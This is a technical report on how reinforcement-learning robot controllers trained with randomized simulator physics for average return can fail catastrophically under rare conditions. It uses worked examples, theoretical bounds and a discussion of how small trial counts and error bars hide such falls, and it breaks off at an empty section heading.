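# Catastrophic failures under rare physical conditions in policies trained for average return

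## Training on randomized physics, and what counts as a rare failure

Reinforcement learning produces robot controllers by trial and error instead of by hand-written rules. The controller, or policy, is usually a neural network that takes in joint angles, body tilt and perhaps a commanded walking speed, and outputs actions such as target angles for the joints. An episode is one run of the policy, from a reset to a fall, a success or a time limit. At every step, a formula written by the engineers computes a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, though many training algorithms count later rewards slightly less. Training gradually changes the network's weights to raise the return.

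Most of this trial and error takes place in a simulator, because a physical robot is slow and a half-trained policy can damage it or hurt somebody. According to Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*, the company trained the walking controller of its Figure 02 humanoid on thousands of simulated copies at once, which gave it years of simulated experience in a few hours.

The simulator computes the robot's motion from dynamics parameters, which include the mass of each limb, the position of the torso's centre of mass, the friction under the feet, the damping in the joints, the strength of the motors, and the delay between a command and its effect. Engineers rarely know the true values. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on moving policies from simulators to machines, gives several reasons. Some properties are hard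 to measure precisely. Manufacturing tolerances make a real robot differ from its design files, and wear then changes its stiffness and the play in its joints. Heat affects motors, sensors and batteries. A draining battery supplies a lower voltage, which reduces the maximum torque the motors can deliver. A policy trained on one set of values can come to depend on them and fail on a machine whose values differ.

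### Randomizing the physics

Domain randomization is the common remedy. Engineers choose a range for each parameter instead of guessing one value, and the simulator draws new values at random, usually at the start of each episode. (The term also covers random colours and lighting for policies that use cameras, but here it means physics only.) The probability distribution of these draws is the training distribution.

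The idea is older than deep learning. In their review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues trace its roots to the Monte Carlo method of computing results from repeated random sampling, which Metropolis and Ulam described in 1949. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues added noise to a robot's sensors and motors during learning, and achieved what the review calls arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. In the best-known early example with deep networks, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table from crude renderings with random textures, lights and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, with no further training on real photographs. They argued that tuning a simulator until it matches a machine is slow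 and error-prone, and that even a well-tuned simulator omits effects such as gear backlash and wear.

The usual reference for randomizing dynamics is *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017), although a few groups had randomized friction, delays or whole physics models earlier. Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table to a target. They randomized 95 parameters, some over very wide ranges. The mass of each link varied from a quarter to four times its default value, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times. On the physical arm, a simple network trained without randomization succeeded in none of 10 trials, while the same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded in about two thirds of 12. The trial counts are small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck. A network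 with memory, which could infer the physics from recent movements, succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. Its success rate fell to 48% when Peng and colleagues held the puck's friction fixed in training and randomized everything else.

The practice is still standard. Aljalbout and colleagues count it among the most widely used ways of coping with simulator error, and current humanoids depend on it. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *HuMBLE*, trained walking policies for three humanoids at the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics, with 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel. These are some of the ranges for two of the robots, all with uniform draws:

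| Parameter | Atlas R1 | Unitree G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Static friction of the feet | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Dynamic friction of the feet | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Mass | torso, −8 to +8 kg | all bodies, × 0.9 to 1.15 |
| Centre of mass of the torso, forwards or back | ±10 cm | ±2.5 cm |
| Centre of mass of the torso, sideways | ±10 cm | ±5 cm |
| Friction in the ankle joints | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.05 |
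| Height of bumps in the ground | none | ±2.5 cm |

Other teams randomize different parameters from Zhang and colleagues, who vary neither motor strength nor delay. For a humanoid that swings by its arms, *SwingBot* (2026) varies arm motor strength from 60% to 120% of nominal and delays actions by up to five control steps. *Efficiently Learning Robust Torque-based Locomotion Through Reinforcement with Model-Based Supervision* (Yan, Egle and colleagues, 2026) varies body mass from 80% to 150% and motor efficiency from 80% to 100% on three simulated two-legged robots.

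### The objective

Let $\xi$ stand for one complete set of dynamics parameters, $p$ for the training distribution, and $J(\pi, \xi)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ when the physics is $\xi$. That inner average is necessary because starting poses, sensor noise and random pushes differ between episodes even when the physics does not. Domain randomization then looks for the policy that achieves

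$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[\, J(\pi, \xi) \,\big].$$

Expected-return training selects the policy with the highest average return, where the return is averaged first within each physical setting and then across settings drawn from the training distribution. Peng and colleagues and Muratore and colleagues both write this objective, in slightly different notation.

The policy does not normally receive $\xi$ as an input. A simulator can supply the true friction coefficient, but a robot on a factory floor does not have that value, so a single network has to work in every setting and can at best infer the physics from how the body responds. The distribution $p$ weights each setting by how often it is drawn, so a large loss under rarely drawn physics may barely change the average return.

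Those weights come from the engineers' judgement. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) observed that earlier work had set the distribution by hand, presumably from domain knowledge and trial and error. To test how much the choice matters, they trained policies for two simulated walking machines in one physics simulator and used a second simulator to stand in for reality. Tuning the mean and spread of the training distribution for performance in the second simulator raised returns there by an average of 102% for one machine and 80% for the other, compared with the default distribution.

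So a condition that is rare in training may not be rare in use. Training draws new physics every ten seconds, but a robot with a heavy torso and feet worn smooth has them in every episode until somebody repairs it, however small the probability that $p$ gave to that combination.

### Measures other than the average

The worst-case return of a policy is the lowest value of $J(\pi, \xi)$ over a stated set of parameters. Max-min training searches for the policy with the highest worst-case return. A policy's worst-case return depends on the set, since widening the set can lower that return but not raise it.

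The 5th percentile of return is the value that returns fall at or below in 5% of the settings drawn from $p$. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over a stated fraction of the worst cases. CVaR at 5% therefore drops if returns below the 5th percentile get worse, even when the percentile itself stays the same. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the fraction shrinks it approaches the return in the worst setting that $p$ can produce. Both measures can also be computed over single episodes instead of parameter settings, but the worst cases then mix low returns caused by chance events, such as a push, with those caused by the physics parameters.

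The success rate is the share of episodes that meet a pass mark, so it depends on how that mark is set. Peng and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the puck ended within 7 cm of the target. Yan and colleagues required five seconds of walking under changing velocity commands and counted a fall as a failure.

### Rare settings, corners, and physics never trained on

A rare regime is a set of dynamics parameters that the training distribution can produce but seldom does. "Seldom" has no sharp threshold, and rare regimes can arise in two ways.

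The training distribution may rarely produce extreme values. Vuong and colleagues drew masses and damping from a Gaussian (bell curve), which puts about 2.3% of draws more than two standard deviations above the mean and roughly one in 740 more than three above. Peng and colleagues drew several parameters on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the value was equally likely. Joint damping between ten and twenty times the default made up half of their range but only about 15% of the draws.

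A robot may get into trouble only in a corner of the parameter space, where several parameters are extreme together, and training rarely samples these corners even when it draws each parameter uniformly. In the Atlas R1 ranges above, suppose the foot friction falls in the most slippery tenth (0.60 to 0.64), the torso mass in the heaviest tenth (6.4 to 8 kg extra), and the centre of mass in the outermost tenth both forwards and to the left (8 to 10 cm each way). Each of these four conditions has a one in ten chance. If the draws are independent, all four coincide once in 10,000, and a batch of 4,096 robots contains no such case about two times in three. This calculation doesn't show whether an Atlas would fall under those conditions.

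With 95 independent parameters, almost every draw puts at least one of them in the top tenth of its range, so extreme values are common. Each particular combination is rare, however, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

This report covers rare settings and corners that training does include, so failures under physics outside the training range are a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues, for example, first trained their policy on flat ground. When they put it on a physical Unitree G1, the robot's stiff ankles made it stumble often, whenever a foot landed at an unusual angle. They then added the random bumps listed in the table, to expose the policy to more ankle angles and impacts. Reweighting the original draws could not have helped, because none of them contained a bump. A policy can still succeed outside the range. Peng and colleagues attached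 a packet of chips to the underside of their puck, a contact that their simulator did not model, and the policy with memory still succeeded in 91% of trials.

What counts as rare depends on the training set-up as much as on the robot. An arm motor at 70% strength is within the training range in *SwingBot* but would be outside the range used by Yan and colleagues. Any change in motor strength would be outside the range used by Zhang and colleagues.

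### A low return and a fall

A catastrophic failure is an outcome such as a fall, a dropped object or a collision. A policy can earn a poor return without one. For example, a robot that walks at half the commanded speed loses reward at every step but doesn't fall. A trial can also fail without a catastrophe. Peng and colleagues count a puck that stops 8 cm from its target as a failure, though the miss does no damage.

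Falls lower the return indirectly. Zhang and colleagues end a simulated episode early if, among other conditions, the torso drops below half a metre while the robot is following velocity commands. The robot also receives a survival bonus of 30 per step, compared with at most 10 for matching the commanded speed and turn rate, so a fall forfeits all later bonuses. A fall in the last half second therefore reduces the return very little, although it would damage a physical machine as much as a fall at the start.

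Policies with similar reported returns can have very different failure rates. On the simulated Unitree H1-2, Yan and colleagues compared a policy trained purely by imitating an expert controller with one trained by their full method. The imitation policy failed in 20% of its trials and the other policy in none, yet their returns were 25,960 and 26,450, a difference of less than 2%. The failure rates are rough because each policy had only about ten trials, but the example still shows why falls need to be counted separately from return.

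### What different kinds of evidence can establish

When a policy fails under a rare physical condition, the objective may have given that condition too little weight, the training algorithm may not have found the best policy for that objective, or the physical parameters may be infeasible, meaning that no policy could do the task under them. A mathematical argument can prove that the policy with the highest average return sometimes fails in a rare regime, but not that any actual robot runs such a policy. Simulated tests across a grid of physical conditions can show where trained policies fail, but they don't identify the cause.

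Finding the cause of a failure requires comparing policies. If a specialist policy trained only on the setting where the failure occurred stays upright there, the task was physically possible. If a general policy trained on the same distribution for CVaR or worst-case return also stays upright, and did not simply have more or better training, that is evidence that the average-return objective caused the failure. Automated search can find failures that random testing would miss, but finding one reveals little about how often it would occur in use. Manipulation experiments study slips and drops instead of falls. Reports from physical robots are the best evidence of whether these failures happen outside a simulator, but engineers seldom know the exact friction, mass and motor strength of a robot when it fell. Without those numbers, it is hard to tell whether the condition was rare in training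 or absent from it.

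## Theory: when maximizing the average sacrifices a rare regime

### Two policies and a slippery floor

Suppose a robot walks on an ordinary floor in 98% of its training episodes and on a slippery floor in the other 2%. Policy A takes long, fast strides. It returns 3,000 on the ordinary floor, but on the slippery floor it falls almost at once and returns 100. Policy B takes shorter steps and returns 2,900 on both. These are made-up numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The average returns are

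$$A:\ 0.98 \times 3{,}000 + 0.02 \times 100 = 2{,}942 \qquad\qquad B:\ 2{,}900.$$

Expected-return training therefore selects A, which falls on every slippery floor, over B, which never falls. A's lead is 42 points, or about 1.4%.

For the general rule, let $q$ be the probability of the rare regime, $g$ the return that the failing policy gains everywhere else, and $L$ the return that it loses inside the regime. Switching from the safe policy to the failing one changes the average by $(1-q)\,g - q\,L$, which is positive when

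$$q < \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

In the example, $g$ is 100 and $L$ is 2,800, so the threshold is 100/2,900, or 3.4%. If slippery floors made up 4% of episodes, training would select B.

If a regime occurs with a probability of one in 100,000, a policy that loses 2,800 points in it still raises its average return by gaining 0.03 points everywhere else. A gain that small would not be noticeable on a training curve.

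The formula also distinguishes sacrificing a regime from failing at an impossible task. If a floor is so slippery that every policy falls on it, $L$ is close to zero because there is nothing to sacrifice. In *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) call a parameter setting feasible if some policy can reach a stated return there. They argue that optimizing the average can be unacceptable where safety or regulation demands good performance in conditions that carry little weight in the average.

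### The price of a fall

If the engineers subtract 3,000 points for every fall, A's return on the slippery floor drops from 100 to −2,900, so $L$ rises to 5,800 and the threshold falls to 100/5,900, or 1.7%. The slippery floor, at 2%, is now above the threshold. A's average is now 2,882 and training selects B, although the robot, the floors and both policies have not changed. The survival bonus that Zhang and colleagues use has a similar effect.

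No single penalty protects every regime, though. For B to have the higher average return, the penalty must exceed $g(1-q)/q - L$, where $L$ is the loss before any penalty. That threshold is 2,100 points when the regime's probability is 2%, about 97,000 at 0.1%, and about 10 million at one in 100,000. Very large penalties can also lead a robot to stand still, since that keeps it from falling. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, had a similar problem with penalties on jerky and inefficient movement. With the full penalties from the start, their simulated four-legged robot learned to stay where it was, so they began with very small penalties and raised them gradually.

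Failure can have unlimited cost in the linear quadratic regulator, a standard test problem in control theory. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise, and the cost is a weighted sum of the squares of the state and action. If a controller fails to stabilize the system, the state grows without limit. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the average cost is then infinite if there is any chance of drawing a system the controller can't stabilize. With an infinite $L$ the threshold is zero, so no gain elsewhere can offset a failure. Walking rewards rarely work like this, because episodes have a time limit and a fall can lose only the reward from the rest of one episode, plus whatever penalty the engineers chose.

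### Why the best average policy would fail at all

The example left out an obvious policy, which is to take long strides on ordinary floors and short steps on slippery ones. It would return 3,000 and 2,900 respectively, and its average of 2,998 would be higher than that of A or B.

In general, if one policy $\pi^*$ is the best at every parameter setting, maximizing the average does not sacrifice any regime, even one with a probability of one in a billion. Let $\hat\pi$ be any policy with the highest average. The difference $J(\pi^*,\xi) - J(\hat\pi,\xi)$ is never negative, because $\pi^*$ is the best at every $\xi$. Its average is at most zero, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest average. The average is therefore exactly zero, which is possible only if the difference is zero almost everywhere. So $\hat\pi$ is also the best at every setting that the training distribution reaches, except perhaps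 on a set with probability zero.

A failure in a feasible rare regime therefore needs a cause beyond the small weight, and there are three candidates:

- **Conflicting demands under unknown physics.** Long strides suit one floor and short steps the other, but as long as the policy's sensor readings are the same on both floors, it has to behave in the same way on both.
- **Limited network capacity.** Even if the readings differ, a network of fixed size may be unable to represent good behaviour for every combination of mass, friction and motor strength. Weights that serve the common combinations then raise the average most.
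- **Imperfect optimization.** The network could represent a better policy, but training sees a finite number of episodes and does not find it.

The remedy depends on the cause of the failure. If the regimes make conflicting demands or the network is too small, which regime loses out depends on the objective, so replacing average return with a different objective would change the outcome. If the optimization is imperfect, the better policy already has a higher average return, and the remedy is more training or better-chosen training experience.

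*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of the argument for cases where no policy is best everywhere. Suppose some policy comes within $C$ points of the best achievable return in every setting. The policy with the highest average then has an average shortfall of at most $C$. Since shortfalls are never negative, its shortfall in a setting with probability $q$ is at most $C/q$. In the floor example, B is within 100 points of the best return on both floors, so $C$ is 100. If the two floors were equally common, the bound would limit the shortfall on either to 200 points. For a floor with a probability of 2%, the bound is 5,000 points, which is more than the whole return and therefore doesn't limit the shortfall.

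### Memory and adaptation

A policy that can work out which physics it faces has less of a conflict to resolve. Chen and colleagues studied this case too. In their model, each episode takes place in one of $M$ equally likely simulators, and the policy isn't told which, but it can use everything that has happened so far in the episode. They compare the average-maximizing policy with the best policy for the simulator at hand. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the shortfall is at most of order

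$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)},$$

where $D$ limits the expected time needed to get from any state to any other. The shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the episode length, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero in long episodes. If every pair of simulators differs clearly somewhere, the shortfall grows only with powers of $\log H$. The proof for that case constructs a policy that runs tests, eliminates simulators until one is left, and then acts optimally for it. According to Chen and colleagues, a policy without memory cannot achieve this in the worst case.

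The condition on $D$ requires that no mistake be permanent, so a fall that ends the episode violates it. Chen and colleagues use a small example to show why this condition matters. The policy must choose one of $M$ actions at the start. In each simulator, only one action leads to a state that gives a reward at every later step. The others lead to states that give none, and the policy cannot go back. Memory does not help because the policy gets evidence about which simulator it is in only after it has chosen. The best available policy picks at random and is wrong with probability $1 - 1/M$.

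In another example from the same paper, a policy with perfect memory may never gather the evidence needed to identify its simulator. One action gives half a point per step in every simulator, while the alternative gives a full point in a single simulator and less than a quarter of a point in all the others. With episodes of 1,000 steps and 4,005 equally likely simulators, trying the alternative even once loses more than a quarter of a point in each of 4,004 simulators, or over 1,001 points in total. It can gain at most 500 points in the remaining one. By the same threshold rule, applied here to the reward lost by exploring, the average-maximizing policy never tries the alternative and scores 500 instead of 1,000 in the rare simulator.

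Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method developed by Kumar and colleagues, estimates physical conditions while a real robot walks. They built it for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. In simulation, they first trained a policy that received the true friction, payload, motor strengths and terrain height, compressed into eight numbers. They then trained a second network to estimate those eight numbers from the last half second of sensor readings and actions. On the robot, this network updates its estimate ten times a second.

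Kumar and colleagues tested the adaptive policy in simulation, with physical conditions that changed about once a second and covered slightly wider ranges than in training. A policy with no information about the physics succeeded in 62.4% of episodes, the adaptive policy in 73.5%, and a policy that received the true values in 76.2%. Estimating the physics therefore gave about four fifths of the improvement that the true values gave. But the policy with the true values still failed in almost a quarter of episodes, and ignorance of the physics cannot explain those failures. Some conditions may have been infeasible or outside the training range, or the network may have been too small or poorly optimized.

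Adaptation also takes time. The friction coefficient has no effect on a robot's motion until a foot begins to slip, so a policy that relies on joint readings can't detect a slippery floor in advance. Kumar and colleagues put plastic on the A1's feet and sent it over an oily plastic sheet, which it crossed in 90% of runs. In the run they plot, the estimate changed as the robot slipped. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) extends the method to two-legged robots and uses about two seconds of history. The estimate can shift before new readings fill that window, but a two-legged robot can fall in less than a second.

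Adding two adaptive policies to the floor example, again with made-up numbers, shows how this affects the average. Policy C takes long strides until it slips and then shortens them, but on a slippery floor its first slip causes a fall half the time. Policy D starts every episode with short steps and lengthens them once it has tested its grip.

| Policy | Ordinary floor (98%) | Slippery floor (2%) | Average |
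|---|---|---|---|
| A: long strides | 3,000 | 100 | 2,942.0 |
| B: short steps | 2,900 | 2,900 | 2,900.0 |
| C: adapts after a slip | 2,990 | 1,450 | 2,959.2 |
| D: tests its grip first | 2,960 | 2,880 | 2,958.4 |

Both adaptive policies beat A and B, so memory helps. Training still selects C over D because C's average return is 0.8 points higher, even though C falls in half of the slippery episodes.

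Training the estimator also gives rare regimes little weight. Kumar and colleagues train it to minimize the squared error averaged over its training data, so a large error under physics that rarely appears in that data adds little to the average.

### Khazad-Dum

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest demonstration of such a sacrifice, using a toy problem. An agent starts in the lower left of a small map and has to reach a target quickly, moving left, right, up or down. The short route crosses a bridge over an abyss, and a longer route avoids the abyss. The agent loses 1/32 of a point per step, or less near the target, and an episode lasts 32 steps. Reaching the target earns 5/32 of a point and stops the losses. An agent that falls can no longer reach the target and loses the full 1/32 on every remaining step.

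Rain makes the bridge slippery by adding a random error to the agent's moves, and heavier rain causes larger errors. The rain's intensity follows an exponential distribution, so light rain is common and heavy rain is rare. The agent does not observe the intensity, but it has memory and plays four episodes in a row under the same rain. Since the rain has no effect off the bridge, the agent can learn how slippery the bridge is only by stepping onto it.

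Greenberg and colleagues trained agents with VariBAD, an existing algorithm that maximizes the average return of a policy with memory, and repeated the training 30 times. The agents learned to try the short path, which in rare cases led them to fall into the abyss. Greenberg and colleagues then kept the algorithm and its settings but used two methods to train for CVaR over the worst 1% of rain intensities. Those agents took the longer path. One of the two methods, RoML, also kept a competitive average return.

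This comparison rules out most other explanations. A safe route existed, so the task was feasible, and the same kind of network learned to take it when the objective changed. The agents also had memory. The remaining explanation is that maximizing average return favored a shorter path in ordinary rain over avoiding a fall in heavy rain.

However, falls are only part of the reason returns are low in heavy rain. Crossing the bridge also causes direct damage, which subtracts three times the rain intensity from the return. If the distribution's parameter of 0.1 is the mean intensity, the only reading that fits the other penalties, then the heaviest 1% of rain does about 1.7 points of damage on average, while the step penalties for a whole episode total at most one point. So the experiment shows that maximizing the average can sacrifice the return in rare conditions, but it is weaker evidence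 about falls in particular. The agent also chooses between two distinct routes, whereas a walking robot can vary its stride, speed and posture continuously.

### How little practice a rare regime gets

Imperfect optimization can produce the same failures even when no trade-off exists. The ideal policy for the two floors averages 2,998. If training finds everything except the short steps for slippery floors, the result is policy A, whose average is 56 points, or 1.9%, lower. If slippery floors made up 0.1% of episodes, the difference would be less than 0.1%. Average return often varies by more than that between training runs. In one of Greenberg and colleagues' benchmarks, which gives a simulated two-legged runner (the half-cheetah) a random body mass, the average return was 1,558 with a standard deviation of 32 across 30 runs.

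The same paper offers weak evidence that ordinary training stops short of the best average. In 5 of 18 benchmarks, including that half-cheetah, oversampling the hard settings gave a slightly higher average than training for the average directly. This could not happen if direct training had reached the maximum, though most of the differences are no larger than the spread between runs. Kumar and colleagues report a clearer case, in which the simulated robot walked unnaturally and performed poorly when they fed the sensor history straight into a single network instead of training a separate estimator. A large enough single network could in principle have done everything the two-part system did, so the poor performance probably came from the training.

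Rare regimes suffer most from this because training seldom visits them. Suppose a robot fails only when five independent, uniformly distributed parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. That happens once in 100,000 draws. Kumar and colleagues trained their walking policy for 1.2 billion simulated steps, with up to 1,000 steps per episode. With one draw per full-length episode, a run of that length would contain 1.2 million episodes, of which about 12 would have all five parameters in the failure range. Their training made 15,000 updates, so almost every update would include no such episode. They also redraw the physics during episodes, about every 250 steps, which would raise the count to around 50 short stretches. They start with mild variations in mass, friction and motor strength and widen them as training goes on, so the extremes appear only towards the end.

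Falls can reduce the practice further. Assume that a fall ends the episode and that the simulator draws new parameters at every reset. In a regime with a probability of 2%, let the robot fall after 50 steps, while all other episodes run for the full 1,000. The regime's share of the training steps is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 50}{0.02 \times 50 + 0.98 \times 1{,}000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

The numbers here are illustrative. The regime still accounts for 2% of the episodes, so the objective has not changed, but the algorithm has a twentieth of the data for learning to stay upright.

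The effect depends on redrawing the parameters at each reset. If each simulated robot keeps its parameters for the whole of training, a robot that falls on a slippery floor starts again on the same floor. The 2% of robots with slippery floors then supply 2% of the steps and about 29% of the episodes, because they begin a new episode every 50 steps. This practice covers only the first 50 steps after a reset, so the policy learns nothing about later steps on slippery floors until it survives that long. Fixed parameters also limit training to 4,096 settings, one for each of the 4,096 robots. The chance that none of these settings lies in the five-parameter corner is about 96%, and in that case the policy never trains there.

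### What the guarantees cover

*Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation learning under changed physics, lists three main theoretical results on domain randomization: bounds by Chen and colleagues, an efficiency result for linear systems by Fujinami and colleagues, and a consistency result for randomization fitted to real data. None of these results guarantees much about performance in a rare regime.

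When parameters vary continuously, the bound by Chen and colleagues is $C/q$ plus a small correction, where $q$ is now the probability of drawing physics close to the real robot's. If such draws occur once in 100,000 episodes, $C/q$ is 100,000 times $C$. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual loss may be much smaller, but the theorem does not rule out the robot falling.

One response is to make the real robot's physics common in training. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that fits a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters to recordings of how the real system moves, then trains for expected return under that distribution. They prove that the distribution concentrates on the true parameters as the recordings accumulate, assuming that the simulator can reproduce the real system at some parameter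 setting and that the recordings contain enough information to identify that setting. With enough data, more than half of the parameters sampled from the distribution lie within any chosen distance of the true values. The bound by Chen and colleagues would then be at most $2C$ plus the correction, however unusual the robot is.

That is a real improvement for a machine whose physics stays fixed. But the theorem is about the parameter estimate and does not limit the policy's loss in the tail of any distribution. In the limit, the fitted distribution collapses to a point and has no tail. If the floor gets wet or a motor weakens after the recording, the robot faces physics that the fitted distribution almost excludes, so the policy gets practically no training on conditions that used to appear occasionally. The identification requirement can also fail. For example, if a robot's feet never slipped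 during the recording, the data cannot distinguish moderate friction from high friction. Fickinger and colleagues show that the fit then approaches a set of parameter values that the data cannot distinguish, and they give no general limit on the size of that set.

The results for linear systems have a similar scope. Fujinami and colleagues prove that domain randomization makes the best possible use of large amounts of data, provided the training distribution is very narrow. With their scaling, the entries of the matrices that describe the system can vary by at most 1/256 across the distribution. By comparison, Peng and colleagues varied the mass of a robot arm's links by a factor of 16. When data are scarce, Fujinami and colleagues' analysis favours robust control, which minimizes the worst case over a set of plausible systems.

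Other work studies whether training finds the controller with the best average performance. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that a standard method does so for a finite sample of linear systems, if the systems are similar enough. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves that a different algorithm stabilizes every sampled system while steadily lowering the average cost. If a system is too rare to appear in the sample, that average omits the infinite cost of failing to stabilize it. The 2026 paper leaves nonlinear systems, which include walking robots, to future work.

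Engineers can also take safety out of the reward and instead set a limit on an expected cost, such as the number of collisions. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that averaging this cost over the randomized physics can underestimate the cost on the real system. A policy with a cost of 0 in 98% of settings and 50 in the other 2% has an average cost of 1, so it satisfies a limit of 1. The paper's method adds a penalty to the cost wherever simulators with different parameters predict different next states. The paper proves that a large enough penalty keeps the real system within the limit, provided some policy can satisfy the stricter constraint.

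The size the proof requires depends on the largest difference between the simulators and the real system. Nobody knows that difference before deployment, so As and colleagues instead use the variance among the simulators' predictions, multiplied by a constant the engineers choose. A rare simulator contributes to that variance roughly in proportion to its probability, so the rarer the dangerous physics is, the larger the constant has to be.

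## What an average return or a success rate can reveal

Papers on robot learning usually sum up a policy in an average return, a success rate or both. In the floor example, policy A falls on the slippery 2% of floors and policy B never falls. The usual measures and some alternatives give these results:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 2,942 | 2,900 |
| Median return | 3,000 | 2,900 |
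| 5th percentile of return | 3,000 | 2,900 |
| Success rate (no fall) | 98% | 100% |
| CVaR at 5% | 1,840 | 2,900 |
| CVaR at 2% | 100 | 2,900 |
| Minimum (return on the worse floor) | 100 | 2,900 |

The mean, the median and the 5th percentile are all higher for A. Falls account for only the lowest 2% of A's returns, so its 5th percentile is 3,000 and does not reflect them. A's worst 5% of cases are two-fifths falls and three-fifths normal walking, so its CVaR at 5% is (2 × 100 + 3 × 3,000)/5 = 1,840. CVaR is higher for B at any fraction below 58%.

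The table uses the exact returns and the true frequency of each floor. A tester has to estimate these from a limited number of episodes, so the falls can go unnoticed in several more ways.

### Dilution

If a regime occurs with probability $p$ in the test, failing every episode there lowers the success rate by at most $p$. A policy that fails every episode in a regime with a probability of 0.1% can still succeed 99.9% of the time overall.

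Conversely, an overall failure rate of $f$ shows only that the failure rate inside the regime is at most $f/p$. To show from the overall rate alone that the policy fails no more than a tenth of the time in that 0.1% regime, a tester would need an overall success rate of at least 99.99%.

### How many trials it takes

If each trial fails independently with probability $q$, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ trials is $(1-q)^N$. For a 1% failure rate and 100 trials this is 37%, so more than a third of such tests find nothing wrong. Setting the chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run of $N$ trials leaves plausible:

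$$(1-q)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{\ln 20}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

| Trials, all successful | Failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically none |

An evaluator needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing it fall would require about 330,000 episodes.

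Tests on physical robots use far fewer trials than this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 that report experiments on a physical robot, 19 don't give the number of trials. Among the papers that state a number per task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common is 10. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for every possible result of ten trials. By its formula, which is slightly more cautious than the one above, ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 72%.

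Comparing two policies takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same formula gives about 2,300 trials per policy to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one.

These calculations require independent trials, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. This matters for rare physics because a hundred trials with one robot on one laboratory floor include a hundred different starting poses, but roughly one body mass, one set of motors and one friction coefficient. The $3/N$ bound then applies to that robot on that floor and gives almost no information about the rest of the training distribution.

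Scoring errors also limit what a test can detect. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), researchers at the Toyota Research Institute had a second group of people check about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical trials. The two groups disagreed about success in 2.3% of the rechecked trials, which is more than the failure rate a rare regime might cause.

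Zhang and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots in parallel, a setup that could run 3,000 episodes in a single batch. Simulated tests are often much smaller. *SOLO* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, describes a stress test with 100 episodes per terrain and no sensor noise or pushes. A fall that requires both a push and slippery ground could not occur in that test.

### Error bars over training runs

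An error bar in a reinforcement learning paper often shows how much the result varied between training runs. Each run uses a different random seed, which changes the network's initial weights and the simulator's random draws. *PGTT* (2025), a paper on four-legged robots crossing obstacles, gives the median and quartiles over five seeds.

Suppose five training runs all produce policy A, and a tester measures each one over 1,000 episodes. In 2% of episodes the return is 2,900 points lower than in the rest, so the returns of single episodes have a standard deviation of 406 points. But the averages of the five runs vary by only about 13 points (406/√1,000). A reader who sees the result reported as 2,942 ± 13 will think the policy is very consistent.

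Reporting the standard deviation of 406 instead would help only a little. If returns followed a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation, only one in 740 would be below about 1,720, and practically none would be near 100. A reader needs the distribution itself, or at least its lower end, to see that one episode in 50 ends in a fall.

Variation between seeds is worth measuring. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an analysis of a video game benchmark in which comparisons based on five runs per game made a meaningless change look like an improvement about half the time. The remedy proposed in that analysis was the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs before averaging. This is a sensible way to find out which algorithm usually trains better, but applied to returns across physical settings, it would discard every fall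 and give A a score of 3,000.

### Sweeps that miss the corners

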